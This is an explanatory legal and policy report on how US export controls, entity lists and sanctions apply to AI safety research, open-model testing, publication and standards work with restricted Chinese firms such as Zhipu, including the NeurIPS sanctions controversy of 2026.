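# Export-control exemptions for AI safety research and standards work with restricted foreign organizations

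## How American export controls apply to AI research

Export controls are laws that restrict what people may send to other countries or reveal to foreigners. In the United States, the State Department licenses arms exports, the Treasury runs sanctions, and the Commerce Department handles civilian goods, software and know-how that could also have military uses. Most AI falls in this last category. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) under a 2018 statute. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) says policymakers deliberately drafted that statute broadly, with emerging technologies and China in mind.

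BIS also keeps the Entity List, a list of foreign organizations to which exports need a license. The list includes Zhipu, a Chinese AI company also known as Z.ai, which releases open models, whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download. Americans may still meet a listed company's staff and read its papers. The restriction applies to goods, software and information that pass to the company, so a researcher has to work out exactly what the company would receive.

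An imaginary case makes the rules easier to follow. An American nonprofit that studies AI safety has a Chinese citizen on its staff, and it wants to do six things with Zhipu:

- publish a joint paper
- test Zhipu's open model
- send Zhipu unpublished findings
- give Zhipu's researchers access to an American model
- lend Zhipu computing time
- draft a test standard together

### Exports, releases and deemed exports

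The regulations define an export more broadly than everyday speech does. *Export*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, covers any shipment or transmission out of the country "in any manner", so emailing a program to Beijing is an export, just as shipping a crate of chips is. If an American organization releases technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, the same section treats the release as an export to that person's country, called a deemed export.

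"Technology" here means only the information necessary to develop, produce or use an item. Source code is the version of a program that people write and read. Object code, the compiled version that a machine runs, falls outside the deemed-export rule, although sending it abroad is still an export.

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Release*, technology or source code is released when a foreign person learns it by inspecting an item, or when someone shares it in speech or writing, in the United States or abroad. An informal conversation at a conference in Singapore can therefore be a release. A tour of a server room is not a release if the visitors learn no technology or source code from what they see. Causing a release by sharing a password instead of a file requires the same authorization as exporting the material.

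According to the University of Pittsburgh's guidance for staff, *Export (EAR 734.2(b)(1) and ITAR 120.17)*, a foreign person in the United States may operate a controlled item without an export license. Giving that person the technology or source code behind the item may require one.

The University of Nevada, Reno's *Deemed exports* explains that the deemed-export rule does not apply to permanent residents or protected persons such as refugees. The nonprofit's Chinese colleague would therefore be exempt if they had a green card. If they are on a work visa, showing them technology or source code that the EAR covers is an export to China. The rule uses a person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, so a colleague born in Shanghai who later became a Canadian citizen would count as Canadian.

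An export to China is treated differently from an export to Zhipu, however, because the Entity List applies to the organizations on it, not to everyone who shares their nationality. The nonprofit can often show its colleague a document that it could not lawfully email to Zhipu. If the colleague then forwards the document to Zhipu, that is a new export, which the nonprofit has to analyze separately.

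### How items are classified

The EAR covers items in the United States, items made there, and items made abroad with certain American parts or technology, according to Berkeley Lab's guide for researchers, *Steps and Considerations for Review of Transactions and Activities with Entities*. Whether a license is needed depends partly on how the item is classified.

BIS publishes the Commerce Control List, which gives each entry a short code. In 4E091, for example, the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology. Some entries control items for reasons such as national security or regional stability, and exporting those items to China generally requires a license. Advanced AI chips, in entry 3A090, are the best-known case. Other entries, often with last three digits in the 990s, control items only for anti-terrorism reasons. On their own, these entries require a license for a handful of countries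 such as Iran and North Korea, but not for China. An item that the EAR covers but no entry names is classified as EAR99.

Much of what a safety researcher produces would probably be EAR99, if the EAR covers it at all. Examples include a script that tests a chatbot for dangerous answers and a private memo on how a model behaved when it seemed to notice a test. EAR99 items are not on the control list and can go to most of the world without a license. But as Cremean points out, items absent from the list are still subject to controls on who receives them and what they are used for.

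### The four ways a transfer can be lawful

The nonprofit should check these in order, and can stop at the first that fits.

1. **The transfer is outside the EAR.** The headings in the Code of Federal Regulations' *15 CFR Part 734* include published material, the results of fundamental research, and patents and standards-related activity, along with a section on activities that are not exports at all. BIS cannot require a license under the EAR for something the EAR does not cover.
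2. **The EAR covers it but requires no license.** To find out, the nonprofit compares the item's classification with the destination, then looks at the recipient and the intended use. Any one of these can create a license requirement.
3. **A license exception applies.** This is a standing permission to export something that would otherwise need a license. Each has its own conditions, and nobody has to apply case by case, though some require notice to BIS.
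4. **BIS grants a license.** The nonprofit applies, waits, and follows whatever conditions BIS attaches.

If none of the four fits, the transfer is unlawful.

Berkeley Lab's guide is similar. It tells reviewers to check whether the activity involves an export to the listed organization, whether the EAR covers the item, and whether the organization's entry applies to all items or only some. For incoming materials, they also check whether the contract requires the lab to send anything back. That question is also worth asking about tests of Zhipu's open model, because downloading the model sends Zhipu nothing, but giving Zhipu a private report on the model's weaknesses might be an export.

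The lab may well reject a project even if it passes the legal test. Its general practice is to decline such activities, and divisional leaders must approve any exception. They weigh reputation, security and the risk of not engaging.

### What changes when the recipient is listed

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License requirements that apply to entities* requires a license, to the extent the entry specifies, whenever a listed organization is a party to the transaction. It also bars license exceptions unless the entry allows them. In a 2008 set of answers to exporters, the Bureau explained that some entries cover every item subject to the EAR, while others exclude items classified as EAR99. Zhipu's entry covers every item subject to the EAR.

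If the memo on model behavior is EAR99 and no exclusion applies, the nonprofit could send it to an unlisted Chinese university without a license, provided nothing about the university or its plans raised a separate problem. It would need a license to send the same memo to Zhipu. If an item needs a license both for what it is and for who receives it, the Bureau of Industry and Security applies both review policies and will deny the application if either one calls for denial, according to its *Entity List*.

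The word "exemption" causes confusion because people use it for several different things. The University of Nevada describes green-card holders as exempt from the deemed-export rule, meaning that no export takes place. Others use the word for an exclusion from the EAR, a gap in one license requirement, or a license exception. The difference may hardly matter with an unlisted partner. With a listed partner such as Zhipu, it can determine whether a license is needed, because an exclusion still applies when the recipient is listed and a license exception usually does not.

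The six plans raise different questions at the outset:

| Plan | What would pass to Zhipu | What to settle first |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a joint paper | The paper, and drafts before it appears | Whether the exclusions for published material and research cover the drafts as well |
| Test its open model | Nothing, unless the nonprofit reports back | What the nonprofit sends, and whether it publishes it |
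| Send unpublished findings | Possibly technology | Whether the research exclusion applies |
| Give access to an American model | Use of the model and its answers | Whether that use transfers any software or technology |
| Lend computing time | Use of chips that stay where they are | Whether the rules treat the service like a supply of chips |
| Draft a test standard | Technical proposals and comments | Whether the work fits the standards exclusion |

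### No provision for safety research as such

As of early December 2026, no exclusion or license exception in the EAR appears to be written for AI safety research. The nonprofit has to rely on general provisions that are equally available to a team trying to make models more powerful. A safety purpose does not change an item's classification or remove Zhipu from the Entity List.

The newest rule on AI follows this pattern. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), published on November 19, requires a license to supply advanced chips to data centers that provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. Following an executive order on terminology, the rule uses "Super Intelligence", or "SI", instead of "AI".

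WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies one notable exception to the data-center requirement. It covers computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, which shops and social media companies use to rank or suggest things to users. The exporter must report the arrangement. BIS says it made the exception because such systems do not pose the same threat to national security. A Chinese retailer can therefore rent a large block of chips to recommend products, but there is no matching exception for a Chinese laboratory that wants the same block for safety tests.

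The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also makes a narrow exception for aviation safety. The version of the rules it publishes generally bars license exceptions for listed organizations, but allows them for certain items that keep civil aircraft safe when the recipient is a listed Indian or Pakistani organization. Both examples are small, and neither helps the nonprofit. But they show that the EAR can include an exception based on purpose, even for a listed recipient, so the form of the regulations doesn't explain why there is none for AI safety.

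### The repealed control on closed model weights

On November 19, 2026, BIS removed the entry for AI models themselves from the control list, where it had been for almost two years. The entry no longer applies, although sources still disagree about this.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a plan to manage the worldwide spread of advanced chips and models, added the entry, 4E091. According to a summary on JD Supra, it covered the weights of closed models (those the developer does not release) trained with 10^26 or more computing operations. The license requirement was worldwide, though an exception would have let companies from the United States and certain allies send weights to many places. The entry excluded all open models. It also excluded closed models less powerful than the best open ones, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions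 aim to protect AI*, so the control would have loosened as open models improved.

The rule also covered non-American developers. Its text, archived as AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), extended the EAR to qualifying weights produced in foreign data centers that ran on controlled chips, including further-trained or compressed weights.

Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the Diffusion Rule. Two days before that date, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. In one version of the announcement, the department said it had "announced" a rescission, and in another that it had "initiated" one, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress. GAO looked into the matter because agencies must report new rules to Congress. It concluded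 in May 2026 that the rule was still legally in effect, even though the department was acting as if it were gone. "Not enforced" was the accurate description at that point, because the department had announced a plan to rescind the rule but had not yet carried it out.

Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) reported over the summer that a formal repeal of the Diffusion Rule was due by the end of the 2026 fiscal year in September. The repeal came about seven weeks late, as part of the November rule on remote access. That rule removed both entry 4E091 and the provision on weights produced abroad, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Some of the Diffusion Rule's chip provisions survive, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The November rule is an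 interim final rule, so it is in force while BIS takes public comments, which are due by January 19, 2027.

The repeal matters less for a partner like Zhipu than for a Chinese company that is not on the Entity List. Closed weights should ordinarily fall back into EAR99 because no Commerce Control List entry now names them. An American developer could then in principle send them to an unlisted Chinese company without a license, as long as no rule on the recipient or the end use prohibited it. Sending the same weights to Zhipu would still require a license, because its Entity List entry covers EAR99 items.

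BIS can also impose a requirement without amending the control list, by telling one company that a particular export now needs a license. Exporters call this notice an is-informed letter. The Entity List rules let officials give it orally if they follow up in writing within two working days, and the November rule adds a similar power over chips. These letters need not be public, so even if the control list has no entry for model weights, an outsider cannot be sure that a given developer is free to send its weights abroad.

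## Finding out whether a partner is restricted

The United States keeps more than a dozen lists of restricted organizations and people, and their effects differ widely. Americans can do almost no business with a company on the Treasury's main sanctions list. A company on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies loses Pentagon contracts, but an American researcher can still work with it. The nonprofit therefore has to find out which lists a partner is on before deciding what to share.

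### Searching the lists

The usual starting point is the Consolidated Screening List, a free government search tool that combines lists from the Commerce, State and Treasury departments. It does not include the Pentagon's list, so the nonprofit would have to check that separately or use a broader tool, such as Indiana University's *NSF/DoW Collaboration Screening Tool*, which searches 15 federal lists.

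Indiana University advises its staff to enter an organization's full legal name, because the lists do not consistently include short acronyms. A search for Zhipu, for example, can easily fail. When BIS listed the company, its notice in the Federal Register (2025) named Beijing Zhipu Huazhang Technology Co., Ltd. and gave two other names, Zhipu AI and Beijing Knowledge Atlas Technology, but not "Z.ai". Nine related companies have their own entries, and a search for "Zhipu" would miss some of them, such as Beijing Lingxin Intelligent Technology. The entries also give street addresses, which help to tell a real match from a coincidence.

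Search results go out of date, too. BIS can add an organization without advance notice, and Zhipu's listing took effect on the day it was published, January 16, 2025. Companies also change their names. *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (Koren and Spicher, 2026) gives the example of Tenco, which BIS listed in 2019 for trying to obtain American electronics for Iranian weapons. BIS had to update the entry in 2022 and 2024 because the company kept renaming itself. The nonprofit should keep a dated record of each search and repeat the search before sending anything new.

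### What each list restricts

The relevant list for Zhipu is the Entity List. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury decides who goes on it. The committee needs reasonable cause to believe, based on "specific and articulable facts", that an organization has acted against American national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. It can add an organization by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one, so any one of the departments could keep Zhipu on the list.

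BIS also keeps the Military End-User List, which names organizations it regards as military users of American goods. For a Chinese organization on this list, the license requirement applies to a specified set of items, which generally excludes EAR99 items. The list is not exhaustive, and the same requirement applies if the nonprofit knows that an unlisted partner is a military user.

The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps the list of Specially Designated Nationals, or SDNs. Americans must freeze an SDN's assets and may not do business with it. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026) explains that the ban covers services as well as goods, so it can apply to help or advice even when no technology is transferred. OFAC also keeps other lists with much narrower effects. One names companies in what the government calls China's military-industrial complex, including Huawei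 and the chipmaker SMIC. Americans may not trade these companies' public securities, but the list does not restrict research with them.

The Pentagon's 1260H list is named after a section of a 2021 defense law. It now has nearly 200 entries, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Department of Defense Adds Major Technology, Automotive and Biotechnology Firms to 1260H* (2026). The June 2026 update added Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, and the search company Baidu. The grounds for listing are broad and include state ownership, help from certain government programs, or simply an address in a zone set up to combine military and civilian industry. Alibaba denies any military ties and is suing. In October it won an injunction protecting Pentagon contractors that share its lobbyists, but it remains on the list, according to Reuters' *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions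 tied to China blacklist*.

Since June 30, 2026, the Pentagon has generally been unable to sign contracts with companies on the 1260H list. A year later the ban will widen to goods and services that include a listed company's products, even when another contractor supplies them. The wider ban could affect an American group that sells the Pentagon a testing service built on Qwen, but it would not affect a group that does no business with the Pentagon.

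The table below treats each list separately. It assumes a Chinese organization whose Entity List entry covers every item subject to the EAR, as Zhipu's does.

| List | Peer review | Co-authorship | Sending code | Selling chips | Sitting on a committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Generally allowed | Allowed, but check unpublished material | License needed unless an exclusion applies | License needed | Allowed, but check what members share |
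| Military End-User List | Generally allowed | Allowed, with the same check for fewer items | License needed for specified items | License needed for specified types | Allowed, with the same check for fewer items |
| SDN list | Unsettled | Unsettled | Prohibited, except perhaps published code | Prohibited | Prohibited if it involves a service |
| Pentagon's 1260H list | No restriction | No restriction | No restriction | No restriction | No restriction |

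"No restriction" means only that this list adds none. Selling Alibaba the most advanced chips still requires a license, because the chips themselves require one for export to China.

### Zhipu, the Beijing Academy and DeepSeek

In May 2024, Zhipu and 15 other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises about developing AI safely, at a summit in Seoul. Zhipu was the first Chinese company to sign, according to Geopolitechs' *Zhipu AI*. BIS listed Zhipu eight months later.

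The Federal Register notice gives a single one-sentence reason for listing Zhipu and the nine related companies, which is that they advance China's military modernization "through the development and integration of advanced artificial intelligence research". The notice cites no contract, product or military customer. It sets a presumption of denial for license applications. Zhipu replied that the decision "lacks factual basis" and would not materially affect its business, because it had its own core technology. Neither side published enough for an outsider to judge who was right.

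The entry that BIS published for Zhipu has no "Footnote 4" designation, although Geopolitechs also reported that it did. The designation would have mattered to researchers outside the United States, because it extends the EAR to more foreign-made goods that depend on American technology.

In March 2025, BIS added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute founded in 2018, to its export control list. According to ABC News' *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list*, the government said the academy and another organization had developed large AI models and advanced chips for military purposes. The academy said it was shocked, called itself a private nonprofit and asked the United States to withdraw the listing. It also pointed to its open work. Chen's *Beijing research lab says inclusion on export control list undermines global AI cooperation* reports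 the academy's own count of around 200 released models and nearly 600 million downloads. This record shows that the academy shares its research, but it doesn't answer the allegation, since a military can use open models too.

The committee sometimes considers research cooperation. The notice that listed Zhipu also removed three Indian nuclear organizations, partly to make joint energy research easier. But BIS presented the removals as support for a partnership with India, and the United States has no comparable partnership with China on AI.

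DeepSeek, probably the best-known Chinese developer of open models, is not on the published Entity List. In June 2026, Reuters' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* (2026) reported that an interagency committee had approved it for listing the year before. According to two people familiar with the matter, the government held off listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. BIS next added to the list in late November, when it named seven companies over the risk that they would divert advanced chips. Eastland and Diaz's *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* identifies them as a Singapore unit of Alibaba, the data-center company Megaspeed, and five more companies in Southeast Asia.

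An approval that BIS has not published does not bind exporters. The nonprofit could therefore send DeepSeek an EAR99 file without a license, unless it knew of a prohibited use or had received an is-informed letter. But DeepSeek's absence from the list does not mean that officials think the company is harmless.

Other restrictions on DeepSeek limit Americans' use of its products. An October order from the Department of Homeland Security removes those products, and tools built on DeepSeek's open-source code, from federal civilian computer systems. Federal vendors must also keep DeepSeek out of their own operations, according to Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026). A safety group with federal contracts would need to read the order before downloading a DeepSeek model, even though the download exports nothing.

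### When listed companies own the partner

A partner may be absent from every list and still belong to a company that is on one. In September 2025, BIS's Affiliates Rule extended Entity List restrictions to any foreign organization at least 50 percent owned by listed parties, alone or together, directly or through other companies. That rule is suspended for now, so the Entity List again does not automatically cover a listed company's legally separate subsidiaries.

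Suppose two companies on the Entity List own 30 percent and 20 percent of a Chinese AI laboratory, and an unlisted university owns the rest. The rule would cover the laboratory because the two stakes add up to 50 percent, although neither is large enough alone. If the laboratory owned 60 percent of a company that tests models, the rule would cover that company too. If the listed companies' stakes were 30 and 19 percent, the rule would not automatically apply, even if those companies chose most of the laboratory's board. According to the National Law Review, this is because the rule is based on ownership, not control.

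The restrictions pass from owners to the companies they own, but not from companies to their owners, so listing Alibaba's Singapore unit would not restrict Alibaba itself. However, officials may add a parent company to the Pentagon's list because of a subsidiary. If the owners face different restrictions, the strictest generally apply. Koren and Spicher report an estimate that the rule added controls on 20,000 companies in China alone.

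The rule took effect on September 29, 2025, but BIS suspended it for one year from November 10, 2025, after Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to ease their trade dispute. On November 9, 2026, BIS extended the suspension through January 10, 2027, to match an extension of the trade truce. The rule will then return unless BIS acts again, so a project that starts this month with an unlisted affiliate might need a license by mid-January.

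Lawyers disagree about whether one part of the rule, a warning sign called Red Flag 29, still applies during the suspension. It covers cases where an exporter knows that a listed party owns part of a foreign partner but cannot find out whether the share reaches 50 percent. The exporter must then settle the question, get a license or find a usable license exception. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) tells clients that this duty continues during the suspension. BIS's original suspension notice, in the Federal Register (2025), suggests that it does not, because the notice suspends all the changes that the Affiliates Rule made, including those to the part of the regulations that contains the red flags. Asking about ownership is sensible in either case. OFAC's own 50 percent rule for companies that SDNs own has never stopped applying.

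Even with the Affiliates Rule suspended, the nonprofit cannot avoid the restrictions on Zhipu by sending a file through an unlisted affiliate. If it knows the affiliate will pass the file on, it is exporting to Zhipu.

### People who work or study at a listed institution

Listing an institution does not put its employees or students on the list. The institution's listing matters if the institution itself is a party to the transaction. Some lists include individuals, so the nonprofit should first search for the person's own name, then ask whether the person would receive the material for themselves or for the institution. The rules do not address each situation explicitly, so the answers below are inferences from who counts as a party.

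If a Zhipu engineer wants a private test script to use at work, the nonprofit should treat the script as an export to Zhipu, even if the engineer gives a personal email address. This does not apply to a former Zhipu engineer who now works at an unlisted university, because Zhipu has no part in the exchange.

It can be harder to tell whether a student's work involves a restricted organization. For example, a doctoral student at a listed Chinese university might spend a year at the nonprofit's office in the United States. Showing the student an EAR99 document is a deemed export to China, which ordinarily needs no license. But the university may become a recipient if a scholarship agreement requires the student to send it regular reports on the research, and so may an institute that stores the student's files on its own servers. The nonprofit should read any such agreement before the visit begins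 and give the student an account on its own system. It should ask the same questions about a professor who has one post at a listed institute and another at an unlisted university, and establish which post the project belongs to.

Sanctions call for more caution, since a service to an employee may also be a service to the employer. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, refuses papers from anyone it "reasonably believes represents or is affiliated with an SDN" under its *Institutional Eligibility* policy. The policy leaves unclear whether a student or a part-time adviser counts as affiliated. Vague rules encourage people to avoid more than the rules prohibit. A computer scientist at an American public university told The Wire China that "everyone tends to overreact in order to be on the safe side."

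### How NeurIPS confused the lists

NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, publishes many of the most influential papers in AI. A California-based foundation runs it, and Chinese researchers are among its largest groups of contributors. Tsinghua University appeared on 390 of its papers in 2025, more than any other institution, according to WIRED's *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics*.

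In its handbook for authors, released on March 23, 2026, NeurIPS said that American law prohibited providing "services", including peer review, editing and publishing, to individuals representing "sanctioned institutions". It would therefore not accept or publish their submissions. Baptista reported for Reuters that in earlier years the conference had turned away only Specially Designated Nationals (SDNs).

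The handbook linked to OFAC's Sanctions List Search instead of defining "sanctioned institutions". The search covers SDNs and organizations on the Treasury's narrower lists. An author who looked up Huawei would have found it there and could reasonably have concluded that NeurIPS would reject a Huawei paper. But Huawei was listed because of the ban on trading its securities, which does not apply to peer review.

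News coverage added to the confusion. WIRED reported that the database included the Entity List, although OFAC's tool covers only Treasury lists. An AI-generated digest attached to Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) wrongly described Huawei and SenseTime as SDNs.

The China Computer Federation, a professional society, responded on March 25. It called on Chinese researchers to stop submitting papers to NeurIPS and reviewing for it, and threatened to remove the conference from its list of recommended venues. The Chinese Association of Automation called for a boycott the next day, according to *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy*, an article in the state-run newspaper Global Times. By the end of the week, at least six scholars, including one who worked at the University of Illinois, had publicly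 declined to serve as area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee reviewing.

On March 27 the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), a large government-affiliated federation, stopped taking applications to fund travel to NeurIPS 2026 and said it would no longer count papers from that conference as representative achievements in its evaluations. Baptista and Global Times both give this date. Some reports say March 26, but on that day an account linked to CAST had published only a critical article.

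Later that day NeurIPS reversed the policy. In its apology, NeurIPS (2026) said it had linked to a tool that covered "a significantly broader set of restrictions" than it had to follow, and blamed a miscommunication between its foundation and its lawyers. The new text bars only SDNs and people affiliated with them, though it mistakenly places OFAC in the State Department instead of the Treasury. Being on the Entity List does not make Zhipu an SDN, so the new policy allows its researchers to submit papers.

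The IEEE, a professional engineering body that publishes journals and technical standards, had made a similar mistake in 2019. After BIS put Huawei on the Entity List that May, the IEEE stopped Huawei employees from reviewing papers, and the China Computer Federation protested then too. The Entity List did restrict exports to Huawei, but the IEEE had misjudged what the restriction covered. According to *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy*, the Commerce Department resolved the matter by clarifying that the EAR did not control peer review as a service. BIS authorized some other contacts, including certain standards work, through a temporary general license.

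*The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* argues that the 2026 correction is the less secure of the two, because it rests on the foundation's own reading of the law, which OFAC has not publicly confirmed. That worry is fair for papers from SDNs but less convincing for Huawei, because a ban on trading securities does not restrict peer review, whether or not OFAC confirms it.

It is unclear whether the law requires NeurIPS to reject an SDN's paper, and no court has decided whether peer review is a prohibited service. Sanctions law exempts information and informational materials, but the exemption may cover only finished work, not help with improving it. In a 2024 settlement, OFAC accepted that sanctioned people could speak at public conferences under certain conditions, including that nobody gave them technical assistance. Twenty years earlier, it had reversed a ruling that would have required journals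 to get permission to edit papers from embargoed countries, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (2026). Both decisions favored academic exchange, but neither directly settles whether a conference may review an SDN's paper.

Even after the reversal, CAST was still refusing in April to count papers from NeurIPS 2026, The Wire China reported. A former area chair said that many colleagues had decided not to submit because they feared it would look "politically incorrect" and harm their careers. CAST and other national bodies had also approached the organizers of Chinese AI conferences about making those events more competitive.

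## Publishing safety research and exchanging it privately

Most open safety research needs no export license because two exclusions put it outside the EAR. One covers information and software that anyone can obtain, and the other covers the results of research that the researchers are free to publish and intend to publish. Neither depends on who receives the material, so both still apply when the recipient is Zhipu.

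### Published information and software

Section 734.7, reproduced in BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, treats unclassified technology or software as published once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". The section's examples include a public library, a subscription that anyone can buy, a talk at an open conference and a post on a public website.

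Research can count as published without peer review, so a blog post qualifies. According to BIS's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), a set of worked answers for exporters, a doctoral thesis does not count as published if readers cannot readily find it in the university library. Copyrighted work can still count as published, because BIS does not regard copyright as a restriction on dissemination.

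A conference is open if all technically qualified members of the public are eligible to attend and may take notes. The organizers can charge a fee that reflects their costs, and they can limit attendance to people invited for their scientific competence. An invitation-only meeting of American and Chinese researchers would not be open if the hosts banned notes.

The exclusion also covers some unpublished material. An author may send a manuscript, dataset or algorithm to foreign co-authors, journal editors, reviewers or the organizers of an open conference, as long as the author intends the information to become public if it is accepted.

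Publishing technology removes it from the EAR, even if exporting it privately would have required a license. When BIS last rewrote these definitions, one commenter called internet posting a "loophole", because a site might be obscure and a post might stay up only briefly. BIS's final rule, also titled *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), kept the provision anyway. Another commenter pointed out that the definition did not address material posted by someone other than its rightful owner. BIS agreed and left such cases to other laws, so the exclusion might not cover a closed model's leaked weights that a researcher finds online.

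The EAR still applies to certain computer files for making firearms and to certain encryption software after publication. This would affect few safety tools, but the nonprofit should check any evaluation program that contains its own encryption.

### Fundamental research

Section 734.8 excludes technology and software that arise from fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish. Research is fundamental if it is in science, engineering or mathematics, its results are ordinarily published and shared broadly, and the researchers have not accepted restrictions on it "for proprietary or national security reasons".

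This exclusion can apply before anyone has drafted a paper. BIS gives the example of a professor who wants to tell a visiting Chinese scientist about unpublished results. The professor probably needs no license if the work was done at the university, the professor intends to publish it and no contract controls its release. The same is true if they meet in China. BIS also warns that the professor should probably assume someone will later question the visitor about anything of military value.

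Research can still qualify for the exclusion if a sponsor has the right to review the paper. The sponsor may check that the paper doesn't reveal confidential information the sponsor supplied. It may also delay publication temporarily to check that publishing won't compromise patent rights. But the research no longer qualifies if the sponsor can also consider keeping the new results as trade secrets, even if it would need the researcher's cooperation to keep them secret. The exclusion applies again once the sponsor has cleared everything for release and the researcher intends to publish it.

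The effect of a confidentiality agreement depends on what it covers. If an American developer gives the nonprofit private details of a model for a study, the exclusion does not cover those details, because they are an input to the research rather than a result of it. The nonprofit's findings can still qualify if the agreement leaves it free to publish them. If the developer can suppress the findings, they are subject to the EAR to the extent that they are technology or software.

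BIS presumes that research at accredited American universities is fundamental. Nonprofits and companies can do fundamental research too, but they do not get that presumption, so they should keep evidence that they intend to publish, such as a publication policy or the terms of their grants. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, research intended for publication qualifies even if no journal accepts it.

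BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016), updated in November 2025, confirms that a company may also work with a listed university if the project remains limited to fundamental research. The answer mentions only universities, but its reasoning should apply to Zhipu too, since the results are outside the EAR no matter who receives them. BIS still considers any transaction with a listed organization a warning sign and advises caution.

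### What the exclusions cover

The table applies the two exclusions to material that a safety group might share.

| Material | Usual position | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Posted paper | Outside the EAR | Classified content |
| Open-source evaluation code | Outside the EAR | Encryption functions, or unpublished additions |
| Draft sent to a co-author | Outside the EAR if the authors intend to publish it | Attachments that they plan to keep private |
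| Private benchmark | The EAR covers the code and perhaps the questions | A decision to publish it |
| Video call about unpublished methods | Outside the EAR if the methods come from fundamental research intended for publication | A plan to keep the methods secret |
| Open model weights | Outside the EAR if anyone may download and share them | A ban on sharing, or private changes to the weights |

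A private benchmark is a test whose questions researchers keep secret so that developers cannot train their models on the answers. That secrecy rules out both exclusions. The code that runs and scores the test is software, which the EAR covers unless an exclusion applies. It is less clear whether the EAR covers the questions. They may not be "technology", although a large set with example answers could help a developer train a model.

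The license terms affect whether open weights count as published. BIS's position on copyright suggests that an ordinary open-source license is compatible with publication. A license that forbids redistributing the weights probably is not, and limiting downloads to approved users may not be either. This is an interpretation, because BIS's 2016 answers do not cover model licenses.

Changing an open model can bring the new version under the EAR. If the nonprofit retrains Zhipu's open model to refuse requests for help with weapons, the new weights are unpublished. The nonprofit can post them publicly without a license, but it would ordinarily need one to email them only to Zhipu.

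### Is private safety advice "technology"?

Suppose the nonprofit develops a training method that makes models less likely to deceive their users. It wants to explain the method to Zhipu but does not plan to publish it, so neither exclusion applies.

The nonprofit first has to decide whether the advice is "technology" under the EAR. *Technology Definitions*, from the Pentagon's Defense Technology Security Administration, reproduces the EAR definition, which covers information "necessary for" developing, producing or using an item, or for a related activity such as maintenance. Information that does not meet this definition is outside the EAR, even if it is secret.

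General advice is probably not controlled. BIS does not count information about an item's basic function or purpose as technology. An argument that developers ought to test models before release should not count either, nor should a warning that models may behave better when they detect a test.

A detailed training recipe, which might specify the data, the behavior to reward and the settings for each stage, is much more likely to count as technology. Under a note in the EAR definition, an item with a changed design is a new item, and the information needed to make the change is technology for that new item. A recipe for turning an existing model into a safer one seems to fit that description, and the note has no exception for modifications that improve safety.

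The hardest case is a memo that explains why the method works but leaves out the settings. A lawyer could argue that the information is not "necessary" because Zhipu can build a model without it, or that it is necessary for building the safer version. The second argument fits the note on modified designs better, but the regulations do not settle the point. Commenters asked BIS to replace "necessary" with "required", which the EAR defines. BIS refused, explaining that "required" describes certain technology on the control list, while the EAR also covers technology not on the list.

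In discussing a related exclusion for nonproprietary descriptions of systems, BIS said that whether the holder would readily share technology with competitors is "a fairly reliable test" of whether the EAR covers it. This test works better for companies than for safety groups. The nonprofit might be willing to give its method to every developer that asked, but not to post it where criminals could study it.

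If the advice is technology, it is probably EAR99, although advice about advanced chips could fall under a listed entry. Sending it to Zhipu would still require a license, because Zhipu's license requirement covers all items subject to the EAR, and BIS confirms that these include EAR99 items. The requirement depends on who receives the advice, so it applies even if the advice could only make a model safer. At most, the safety benefit might help the nonprofit's license application.

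The regulations settle that much, but lawyers still have to judge whether a particular memo is technology. The nonprofit can ask BIS for an advisory opinion, but under BIS's regulations it may not rely on the opinion as a determination that the EAR covers the memo.

Explaining an unpublished method on a video call is subject to the same license requirements as emailing it. BIS applies a listed organization's license requirements to its employees, though not to students at a listed university. Telling a Zhipu engineer visiting California about unpublished technology may therefore require a license as a deemed export.

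The EAR generally does not control services as such, and BIS says that a consultant to a foreign company needs a license only if the work releases technology that requires one. The nonprofit's staff can therefore still discuss published papers with Zhipu, ask questions and compare results from research they intend to publish. They should agree on the topics before the call, since it is easy to start discussing private methods when answering a question.

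### Support for weapons and military intelligence

Section 744.6 restricts what Americans do as well as what they export. eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"*, the government's online text of the section, requires a license to "support" nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles in specified circumstances. It also requires one to support military-intelligence users and uses in China, Russia and several other countries. BIS reviews applications to support military intelligence with a presumption of denial.

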